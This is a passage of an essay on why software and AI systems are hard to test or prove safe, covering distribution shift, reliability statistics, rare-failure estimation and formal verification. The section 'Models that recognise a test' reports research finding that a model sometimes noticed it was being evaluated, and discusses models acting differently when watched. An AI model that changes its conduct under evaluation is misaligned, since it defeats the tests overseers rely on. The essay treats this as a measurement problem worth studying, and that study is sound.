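Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to measure what happens with almost no shift. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that had been used for years in competitions between image-recognition models. They built a new test set by following the original recipe as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and paying workers to check the labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models ranked in nearly the same order as before, which suggests that years of competition on one test set had not simply produced models fitted to it.

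Much of the drop came from how the second set was built. To match the difficulty of the two sets, the researchers had estimated how readily workers accepted each photograph's label. Each estimate came from only a few workers, so some photographs were selected because their estimates were too high, which made the new set harder than it seemed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, corrected for this and found that about 3.6 points of an average drop of 11.7 remained unexplained. This is reassuring about the models but not about data collection, because careful researchers tried to sample the same distribution again and got a different one for a reason they hadn't noticed.

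The *WILDS* benchmark (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected shifts in data that occur in real work. In one of its ten datasets, a program looks for tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. The researchers trained it on images from three hospitals. It was right about 93% of the time on other images from those hospitals, but only about 70% of the time on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Hospitals stain their tissue slightly differently, though a pathologist would hardly notice the difference.

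Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, later raised the figure for the new hospital to about 90% by randomly varying the stain colours during training. This good result depended on someone knowing that stain was what varied, which in Smith's terms means that a person had improved the model of the world.

These were fairly small programs. The problem has shrunk to some extent in models that developers first train on an enormous general collection and then adapt to particular tasks. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and an older recogniser, ResNet-101, both scored about 76% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, ResNet-101 fell to 25% and CLIP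 only to 60%.

But CLIP was trained on images from the internet, which include many sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) trained versions of CLIP on large collections with drawings and other renditions removed. These versions lost much of CLIP's advantage on such pictures, which suggests that CLIP had coped with the shift largely because the shift was smaller for CLIP.

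*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to large models. It tested them on photographs distorted in six ways designed to be unlike anything in collections from the web. Many current models had difficulty with these pictures, but the best ones matched or beat the best human observers in a laboratory test. So some of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar pictures. The two results are compatible, since a model can gain a great deal from having seen sketches and still cope with some things it hasn't seen.

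*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten large models pretrained on tissue images. All ten strongly encoded which hospital an image came from. Biological features outweighed hospital features in only one model, and only slightly. When programs built on these models misidentified the type of cancer, the errors tended to come from an image's resemblance to others from the same hospital. Newer models may do better, but size alone had not removed the problem that *WILDS* measured.

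### How much of the argument transfers

Smith's first premise, that a programmer writes a description of the world into the program, is mostly false of learned systems. For example, nobody wrote a description of a tumour into the *WILDS* program. His second premise, that the available checks compare a program only with a model, is also weaker than it was, because held-out examples are records of the world and some may contain things that no designer thought of.

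If 10,000 test images are drawn independently from the distribution that a program will meet in use, the chance that its measured accuracy is more than two percentage points from its true accuracy is less than one in a thousand. This is a mathematical result about how a program relates to the world, which is roughly the kind of theory Smith said was missing in 1985. It holds even if no one understands the program. But it doesn't apply to any other distribution, and Recht and colleagues couldn't satisfy its assumption about how the images are drawn even when they tried.

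Thule is a fair test of how much training on real data would have helped. If RCA, which built the station, had trained a classifier on a month of radar recordings, the system would probably have learned to ignore the moon, because the moon would have been in them. The recordings might also have included vehicles and signal generators, but not the satellites of 1961 or a Soviet attack. Every example labelled "missile" would therefore have come from American tests or a simulation, so half of the training data would still have depended on a model of what a Soviet attack would look like.

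People also choose what to record. According to Time, the moon's echoes took 2.6 seconds to return but looked on the screens just like echoes from much nearer missiles. A radar with a range of 2,500 nautical miles should receive its echoes within about three hundredths of a second. Most likely, it had sent out many more pulses by the time the moon's echo arrived, and the system matched the echo to a recent one. Wainstein and colleagues report that the remedy included better gating, which filters the returns the system accepts. If the recordings had kept only the apparent distance, a moon echo and a missile echo could have been identical, and a program could not have learned to tell them apart from any number of such recordings.

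Labels raise a similar problem. The digit reader's ten probabilities must add up to one even when the input is a letter A, and it may well put nearly all of the probability on a four. Whoever chose the labels adopted a model of the world that contains only digits. The held-out test can't show whether that model is adequate, because every image in it has a digit as its label.

Smith returned to these matters in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He thought learned systems were a real advance on the artificial intelligence of the 1980s, which needed a world already divided into neat objects and properties. Learned systems start from finer detail, such as pixels, and can pick up patterns nobody has a word for. But he called what they do reckoning and distinguished it from judgment. Judgment, in his sense, requires a commitment to the world, so that someone who finds that their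 representation conflicts with the world will give up the representation. He did not think learned systems had this commitment, and he doubted that better versions of the same techniques would supply it.

It is hard to say what measurement would settle whether a machine is committed to the world. It is easier to test the narrower question of whether a system can recognise that its categories don't fit a case. The digit reader can't do this, but the staff at NORAD could, because a massive attack without a single predicted impact made no sense to them. Current language models are somewhere in between. They can answer that a question rests on a mistake, which Smith's 2019 verdict hardly allows for. But a language model that suggests checking for the moon may do so because its training data covered Thule. In that case, the suggestion would be poor evidence of how the model will handle something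 nobody has written about.

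## The statistical argument that testing cannot show very low failure rates

A test on 10,000 images can measure a program's accuracy to within two percentage points, but it reveals almost nothing about a failure that happens once in ten million images. Showing a lower failure rate takes a longer test, and for the rates that engineers want in an airliner's controls, the test would last hundreds of thousands of years. This statistical objection applies even when test conditions are perfectly realistic, because it concerns only the length of the test. People often confuse it with Parnas and Smith's objection that nobody could test SDI under realistic conditions at all.

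### Testing SDI before its first use

Parnas based his argument on experience with ordinary military software. Engineers tested even minor changes to an aircraft's program on the ground and then in flights that came close to battle conditions, but bugs still appeared in battle. People then fixed them in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He thought software became reliable only through such repairs, and a nuclear war would leave no time for them. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), Parnas added that the United States could not give up deterrence for a defence that nobody could verify by using it.

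Robert Jarrell, a defence consultant, replied in the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) that the United States relied on its nuclear missiles even though it had never launched a full-scale attack to check that they worked. He also thought simulation would be enough, because a program responds the same way to the same inputs, whether they come from a real attack or from a device that imitates one.

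That was true of the programs of 1989, but it helps only if the imitation is accurate, and Smith had already explained why nobody could check its accuracy. The SDI office's own *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative. Final report* also found gaps between the testing the system needed and the technology likely to be available.

This objection does not apply to most learned systems. The maker of a translation program, for example, can try it on real letters before selling it, and can release it to a few customers first. The objection still applies to a system meant for an event that has never happened, whether or not the system learned from data.

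### How long a failure-free test has to be

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the statistical objection precise. They considered software for aircraft and nuclear reactors, where the acceptable probability of failure was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Software failures are unpredictable because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, even though software doesn't wear out and always produces the same result for a given input in a given state.

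Suppose a program fails on each input with probability *p* and receives *K* inputs an hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). When *p* is small, this is very nearly *e*^(−*rt*), where *r* = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour.

Suppose that a test of *t* hours produces no failures. If the true failure rate were 3/*t* per hour, the chance of this would be *e*⁻³, or about 5%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. Statisticians therefore call 3/*t* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This means that a program with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the tested program has a 95% chance of being better than the bound.

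To bring the bound down to 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, *t* has to be 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running copies in parallel reduces the time needed, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a program would run before its first failure if it just met a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. The answer was 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They said testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because each one needed an expensive fault-tolerant computer.

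Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, reliability researchers in London, published a similar argument the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that a program that has run for *n* hours without failing has about even odds of running for another *n* hours without a failure.

The rule depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Take someone who thought every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. We can imitate that belief by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 to serve as the failure probability. We then draw another random number for each test, and count the test as a failure if its number is below the first one. After *n* tests there are *n* + 1 numbers, and no failures means that the first number is the smallest. Since any of them is equally likely to be the smallest, the chance of that is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance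 that *n* + *m* tests all pass is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by the same reasoning. So once *n* tests have passed, the chance that the next *m* will pass as well is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

which is almost exactly one half when *m* equals *n*. The same formula shows how much testing it takes to be nearly certain of a short mission. To leave only a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in the next ten hours, the program must already have run for about 10 billion hours. A tester who has other good reasons to trust the program can start from better odds, but those reasons then have to come from somewhere other than the test.

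### Debugging does not shorten the wait

When a program fails during testing, testers usually fix the fault and continue, so the program improves. Statisticians had built reliability growth models that used the pattern of earlier failures to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. These predictions might have made it unnecessary to test the final version for so long.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated failure rates from an experiment in which researchers had removed faults from six programs one at a time. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and about 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line fitted the logarithms of these figures fairly well, with each repair dividing the failure rate by about four. Butler and Finelli extended the line and estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft target. But nobody can repair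 a fault before it has caused a failure, and at ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. In the other five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini showed the same diminishing returns in the published failure times of a real system. The figures below are rounded.

| Failures so far | Total running time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) | Running time ÷ mean time to failure |
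| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6,400 | 290 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,200 | 440 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,000 | 780 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,400 | 1,050 | 71 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

They also cited a 1984 study of large IBM systems by Edward Adams (not the author of the 1990 thesis on SDI). About a third of the faults he studied would each show up only once in about 5,000 years of execution. A system with a thousand such faults would fail about once every five years, and repairing one would lower its failure rate by a tenth of a percent.

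### Slow systems and modest targets

A system that seldom has to act needs much less testing time. Butler and Finelli kept the aircraft target and assumed that each test took a tenth of a second. A system that received one input an hour would then need about 32 years of testing, and one that received one input a month would need 16 days. They set this exception aside because a flight-control program needs ten or more inputs a second, and programs that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. Checking whether an answer is right can also take longer than producing it.

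A less demanding target also reduces the amount of testing needed. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its software-based main protection system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and its hard-wired backup had a target of one in 10,000. Supporting even the stricter target with 99% confidence takes only about 46,000 failure-free tests. The statistical argument therefore applies only to extreme reliability requirements and is no reason to distrust software in general.

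### What the calculation takes for granted

Four assumptions lie behind the 3/*t* bound:

- the tests come from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system meets in real use;
- someone can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one;
- the result of one test doesn't affect the chance of failure in another;
- the system stays the same.

If the test contains too few of the difficult cases, the bound on the failure rate will be too low. This is the problem of distribution shift again, and running the test longer does not fix it, because the added cases come from the same wrong distribution.

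If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound on the failure rate only doubles. But if the judge can't recognise one kind of failure at all, such as an invented court case with a plausible name, a test that finds no failures gives no bound on that kind, however many questions it has. The assumption that the judge can recognise every kind of failure was fairly safe for much traditional software, where an engineer could compare an output with a calculated value, but it is much weaker for a language model that writes legal advice.

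Assuming that test results are independent makes the mathematics simple. Salako and Zhao worked out what can happen when a tester has some doubt about that assumption. In their model, a program fails on a certain fraction of demands, and a separate number gives the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every result is the same as the one before. A program that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands then has nearly a 99.99% chance of passing the first test, and if it does, it also passes the next million, so those further tests provide no new information.

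Salako and Zhao then considered testers who thought independence probable but allowed a 5% chance that successes and failures came in clusters. The testers also allowed a 5% chance that successes and failures alternated, but this made no visible difference. If the testers were certain of independence, their confidence in the program would rise towards 100% as clean tests accumulated. The lowest confidence consistent with their doubts also rises at first, but then peaks and falls towards zero.

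A very long run of successful tests can reduce confidence in a program. Even a good program has some small chance of failing, so if the tests are independent, an extremely long run without a failure is surprising. It isn't surprising if every test is too easy or the judge is missing the failures, and after enough successes that becomes the better explanation. The calculation always places the doubt where it does the most harm, so it shows the worst case for a tester's confidence, not the usual one. The effect is probably much smaller for a tester who thinks the program may have no faults.

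Failures can also cluster for ordinary reasons. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) mention failures that corrupt a program's internal state and aircraft that fly into a spell of bad weather. They regard independence as a reasonable assumption for a system that acts rarely and starts afresh each time. Separate conversations with a language model roughly fit that description, but messages within a conversation do not, because an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later reply. Testers should therefore count each whole conversation, or each whole task an agent performs, as one test. Three million rewordings of the same thousand questions would not amount to three million independent tests either.

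The remaining assumption is that the system doesn't change. A frozen language model satisfies it well, since every copy has the same parameters. But a new round of training can change every parameter, whereas a repair to a hand-written program usually leaves most of its lines unchanged. A model that has stopped making one mistake may have started making another, so its maker can't assume the old test results still apply.

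### Three million questions

Testing a language model takes far less time than testing an aircraft's controls, because computers can answer many queries at once and the queries don't have to arrive at the rate they would in actual use. With *n* failure-free queries in place of *t* hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so three million queries support a claim of fewer than one failure in a million. If each query costs a cent to run and grade, the test costs $30,000. A single failure raises the number of queries required to about 4.7 million.

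Butler and Finelli's premise that testing is slow largely doesn't hold for language models, but the number of uses has grown as well. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures daily. By the even-odds rule, three million tests without a failure give an even chance that the next three million queries will also have none, and users would send that many in a little over four minutes.

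A thousand failures a day would hardly be noticeable among the model's other mistakes if they were wrong dates, but would be serious if they were usable instructions for making a poison. To support a claim of at most one failure a day, the maker would need three billion failure-free queries. These would cost $30 million at a cent each, and the maker would also need a judge it could trust to check every answer. Such a test is conceivable, unlike one that lasts 340,000 years, but no one could run it on every new version of a model.

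### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities without waiting for failures to happen by chance. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small models and simple events, such as a particular word being the model's most likely next word, and estimated probabilities from about one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. Methods based on importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, worked best.

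Importance sampling draws examples from an altered source in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the alteration. Angell and colleagues apply it to harmful answers. They adjust the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

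For example, suppose 100 out of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 2,000 times more likely to come from that version than from the original model. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, so the 100 together count as 0.05 of one. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁴ for the original model. If the researchers had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

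The estimate can still miss a kind of failure that occurs in the original model but rarely in the unsafe version, because a sample from the unsafe version probably won't contain it. The method also estimates risk for one query at a time, so it doesn't predict which queries people will send.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) deals with that problem by extrapolation. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each query has some chance of producing a certain unwanted behaviour, which the paper calls its elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most queries, and the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries where it is highest. The more queries people send, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them is likely to be.

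To forecast the worst of *n* queries, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They use extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record. For the highest scores, a plot of the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score should be roughly a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the highest scores in their test set and extend it until the fraction is 1/*n*. They expect the worst of *n* queries to have about the score at that point.

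On this line, −ln *p* for the worst of *n* queries shrinks as a power of *n*. Suppose it halves whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 test queries produces the behaviour once in 100 million attempts, the worst of 1,000 will produce it once in 10,000 attempts, the worst of 10,000 once in 100, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. A company that tested only the first 100 queries would probably not see the behaviour.

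The forecasts held up for up to a thousand times more queries than the researchers used to make them. The behaviours included helping to make dangerous chemicals and attempting to gain power. Butler and Finelli rejected a similar kind of extrapolation, but the one they considered had to extend a line across eleven powers of ten and could not be checked. Jones and colleagues extrapolated across three at most and could compare their forecasts with what happened. They acknowledge that they did not add uncertainty estimates to the forecasts or test whether each evaluation set captured the extreme tail. They also say they hope that past queries are representative of future ones, so their forecasts still depend on the assumption about the operational profile.

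Work on the problem continues in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). Both cite Angell and colleagues, as well as subset simulation, a 2001 engineering method that treats a rare event as the last in a chain of more common ones. If each of six steps has a one-in-ten chance once the step before it has happened, the final event has a one-in-a-million chance, but no single step is hard to sample.

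### Models that recognise a test

Jarrell defended simulation on the assumption that a program can't tell a test from the real thing. Some language models can now do so, at least part of the time. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that a model sometimes mentioned in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Over one experimental training run, the share of tests in which this happened rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found evidence that this awareness made the model less likely to act covertly.

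This breaks the assumption that tests come from the operational profile. Whether a situation looks staged is a feature of the input, so if staged-looking situations are common in tests and rare in use, the two distributions differ. Testing itself produces this difference, so more tests of the same kind won't remove it.

The harm depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. If it recognises a random 20.6% of three million tests, the other 79.4% still count, and the bound rises only from 1 in a million to about 1.26 in a million. But recognition is unlikely to be random. A test of whether a model will steal a password needs an accessible password and a reason to take it, and these may make the test look staged. If the model recognised 99.9% of three million such tests, only 3,000 would count, and the bound would be 1 in 1,000. Counting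 mentions of tests in the written reasoning may also understate the problem, since a model could change its behaviour without mentioning a test.

One remedy is to build tests from real use, because a stored question from a real user has nothing artificial for a model to detect. Jones and colleagues suggest making tests from earlier queries or running a small trial with real users, though their purpose is to make the test queries resemble future ones. Building such tests is harder for an agent, because the test also has to supply the files, web pages and replies that the agent's actions would lead to. When the agent does something that nobody did in the original case, there is no record of what would have happened next, so the testers have to make it up.

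## What mathematical proof can establish about programs and neural networks

A proof about a program can cover every possible input, so nobody has to sample test cases or wait for a rare failure. In one of the essays he sent with his resignation, Parnas explained why he didn't think proofs would work for SDI. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that did easily defined mathematical tasks. He had never seen one for a model of the earth's gravity field, for example. Long proofs that only their author reads tend to contain mistakes, and SDI had no specification to prove its software against. The software also had to keep working after an enemy had destroyed some of its hardware. In 20 years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would survive a hardware failure, and it made "extremely unrealistic assumptions".

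### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had already argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, restated it and used it. Even with this scrutiny, the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture took 11 years to find. De Millo and his colleagues thought nobody would give a program's proof this attention. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED".

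McCarthy (1989) replied in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that researchers had always expected such proofs to be long and dull, which was why they wanted computers to check them. A program called a proof assistant does this, accepting a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In some, a small core does all the checking. De Millo and colleagues were right that trust has a social side, since people still have to examine the core, but people can examine it once instead of examining every proof.

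A proof assistant helps less with another of their objections, that real specifications are long, peculiar and always changing. The French national railway's payroll, for example, had more than 3,000 pay rates. A computer can check that a program applies the rates in the specification, but not whether the staff are entitled to those rates.

The philosopher James Fetzer objected on different grounds in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no proof can guarantee how a program will behave when it runs on a computer, because that is a physical process. Ten researchers answered in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer said that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised one.

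Fetzer was right that a proof cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave, but as Barwise pointed out, the same is true of all applied mathematics. Fetzer's distinction between abstract programs and physical machines is still useful because it suggests where a program that has been proved correct might fail: in the hardware, in the software that translates or runs it, or in anything else the proof assumes.

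### A verified kernel and a verified compiler

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault there can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

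They described the kernel's behaviour at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed version that includes the data structures, and the C code itself. Then they proved that each level does only what the level above it permits. Most of what they had to prove concerned invariants, facts that every operation must preserve. For example, suppose a kernel keeps its waiting tasks in a list where each entry points to the next and previous entries. Adding an entry briefly breaks the list. The proof has to show that the list is whole again afterwards and that nothing else in the kernel can damage it.

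Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says that the proof covered 7,500 lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 300 lines of verified code. At that rate, the 10 million lines expected for SDI would take about 33,000 person-years, even if the difficulty grew no faster than the length of the program.

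So Parnas's figure of 500 lines is out of date, but SDI would still have been more than a thousand times larger than the part of seL4 that the team verified. Ladkin was agnostic about scale, because provers keep improving and he knew of no good argument that very large systems can't be verified. The seL4 team could also choose a design that was easy to verify. They ran the kernel on a single processor and mostly kept interrupts switched off, because proofs about events that happen in an unpredictable order are much harder. A battle-management program would have had to handle such events.

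The seL4 kernel's defect history fits Fetzer's distinction well. The seL4 project says that no functional correctness defect has been found in verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. But developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the startup code and the assumptions about hardware and the compiler. This is the project's own account, but the comparison is fairly good because the verified and unverified code belong to the same kernel. More recently, Anthropic reported a number of the problems that seL4 fixed in version 17.0.0. According to the project, they were in parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover.

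One of the original assumptions was that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, works correctly. Heiser (2026) calls the usual compiler, GCC, "likely buggy" and notes that it may not follow the interpretation of C used in the proof. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the machine code correctly implements the C code. This and the security proofs had brought the total to 1.3 million lines of proof by the time of seL4's *Fact Sheet*.

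Another way to deal with the compiler is to verify it. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues did this with CompCert, a C compiler whose proof and code came to about 42,000 lines in 2009, after roughly three person-years of work. Testers later spent six CPU-years running randomly generated programs through several compilers. In a passage that seL4 quotes, they say that the early 2011 version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could not find errors that produced wrong code. They had found such errors in earlier versions of CompCert, in parts that the proof did not cover.

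### Proofs written by language models

Few other projects followed these examples because the bugs in most software cost less than the proofs that would remove them, as Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction*. He expects language models to change this. When he wrote, the models were fairly good at writing proofs for proof assistants, although an expert still had to guide them.

Language models are suited to writing proofs about programs because a proof assistant rejects any proof with an invalid step. A model that makes up steps wastes time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the proof assistant has a fault. Nobody has to understand the model's parameters to check the proof. A learned system can therefore write a program that comes with a proof, even though nobody can prove much about the system itself.

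GPT-4, released in 2023, proved only 20% of a selection of theorems from the seL4 project, although nearly 40% of them needed just one line of proof. A later 7-billion-parameter model, trained specially for this work, proved about 52% of 660 seL4 theorems. The selections were different, so the figures are only a rough measure of progress, and neither is much evidence about the largest models of 2026.

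AI agents have also produced the proof for a complete working program, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The blogger kirancodes tested the program with many generated inputs and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, count two bugs after 105 million executions, both outside the verified code.

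If proofs become easy to produce, writing specifications will become a larger share of the work. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, wants AI systems to supply formal proofs with their code, but considers specifying what the code should do a serious obstacle in itself. De Millo and colleagues had made the related argument that proving a program meets its specification is useful only if the two have independent origins. If the same agent writes both, it can make the same mistake in each and still prove that they agree.

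Some important properties are easy to state. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) describes a proof that everyone who sends a transaction on a blockchain can pay the fee when the transaction runs. If someone can't, the whole chain stops. The company first proved this property for a model of its balance checks, and only later proved that the actual C++ function behaves like the model.

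### Checking a neural network

The digit reader's code is only a few lines long, and it would be easy to prove that it multiplies and adds correctly. The proof would be of little use, because the parameters determine whether the reader recognises an eight. Researchers therefore look for properties of the whole function, including its parameters, and the property they study most is local robustness.

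Take an image *x* and a small number ε. A classifier *f* is locally robust at *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ such that |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

In words, no change of up to ε in each pixel can change the label.

For the digit reader, this takes one line of arithmetic. In the earlier example the odds of a three over an eight were 10 to 1, so the gap between their scores was ln 10, or 2.30. The two digits' parameters differed by 0.5 per pixel on average over 784 pixels, so a change of ε in every pixel can reduce the gap by at most 392ε. The eight can't outscore the three if ε is below 2.30/392, or about 0.0059. Repeating the calculation for the other eight digits would complete the proof.

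Most neural networks have layers of units between the inputs and the scores. A common kind, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), computes a weighted sum *z* and outputs max(0, *z*), so it passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Imagine a very small network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, two ReLUs and a margin *g*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)
*h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)
*g* = 0.3 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

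The label stays the same as long as *g* is positive. Both inputs are 0.5, and ε is 0.1.

A bounding method works out the range of each quantity in turn. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so *a* − *b* lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and each ReLU outputs at most 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the label can't change. It doesn't show that the label can change either, because the calculation allows *h*₁ and *h*₂ to both be 0.2, which is impossible.

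A solver can settle the question by splitting it into two cases. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, then *h*₂ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If *b* is larger, then *h*₁ is 0 and the margin is again at least 0.1. Since the margin is always positive, the network is locally robust. If the formula for *g* had started from 0.15, the solver would have found a counterexample at *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, where the margin is −0.05.

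Every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 50 of them can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. The best tools use good bounds to eliminate most cases before splitting the rest, but no known method avoids this growth for every network.

Researchers have run a yearly competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Its networks have ranged from some with 300 ReLUs to an image recogniser with about 138 million parameters. The difficulty of verification depends largely on how many ReLUs remain undecided, and a small enough ε leaves hardly any, so a huge network is not necessarily hard to verify. Fetzer's gap is present here too, since a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on a computer that rounds its numbers.

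### Why nobody proves that a network recognises pedestrians

The maker of a self-driving car would like to prove that its network recognises every pedestrian. Stating this as a theorem would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. No such definition exists, and anyone who had one could use it instead of the network to recognise pedestrians.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled, but it is a poor substitute. A network that answers "pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust. If a person in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a white wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat may change by nearly 1, far more than an ε of 0.01 allows. A much larger ε doesn't help, because at 0.5 the permitted changes can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no network could be robust on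 images with different labels. Each proof also covers only one starting image, so any claim about how often the network will be robust in use is still statistical.

Engineers can write better specifications when the inputs have a clear meaning. The 300-ReLU networks in the competition came from research on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has five inputs: the distance to another aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. An engineer can specify which advice would be wrong when the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, and a solver can check every combination of inputs that fits that description. Parnas's limit on size has therefore risen for neural networks as well, but his objection about missing specifications still applies.

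### A world model, a specification and a verifier

McCarthy thought it important to distinguish a program's outputs from what happens as a result. His example was a program that directs aircraft landing at an airport. We can prove from its code that it never clears an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. To prove that the aircraft land safely, we also need a theory of sensors, radios and pilots, including whether the pilots follow instructions.

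*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the second kind of proof for advanced AI systems. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world outside it. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

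Researchers have made the most progress on the verifier, but critics reply that the world model and the specification were always the missing parts. The guarantee is only as good as the world model, which is Smith's objection about relative consistency again. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict what people do after reading its answers, and the specification would have to define harm.

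Proponents answer that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of being exact, so that the proof holds for any world within the range. AI systems could help write the model and the specification for people to review. Engineers could also compare the model's predictions with events while the system runs, and switch to a simpler, safer controller when the two don't match. This is a reasonable answer for a power grid or a factory, where engineers already have good models and a safe fallback. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody knows how wide the range of possibilities would have to be, and a harmful message can't be taken back once someone has read it.

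ARIA, a British government research agency, has backed Dalrymple's programme on these ideas with £59 million. So far nobody appears to have produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose language model.

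## Defect data, training experiments and the argument from size

Proofs now cover programs of several thousand lines, and SDI would have needed 10 million. But most of the programs people rely on have not been proved correct. People trust them because the programmers understood what they were building and users found many of the remaining bugs. Parnas's argument from size was that nobody could understand SDI's software as a whole, however good the programmers were.

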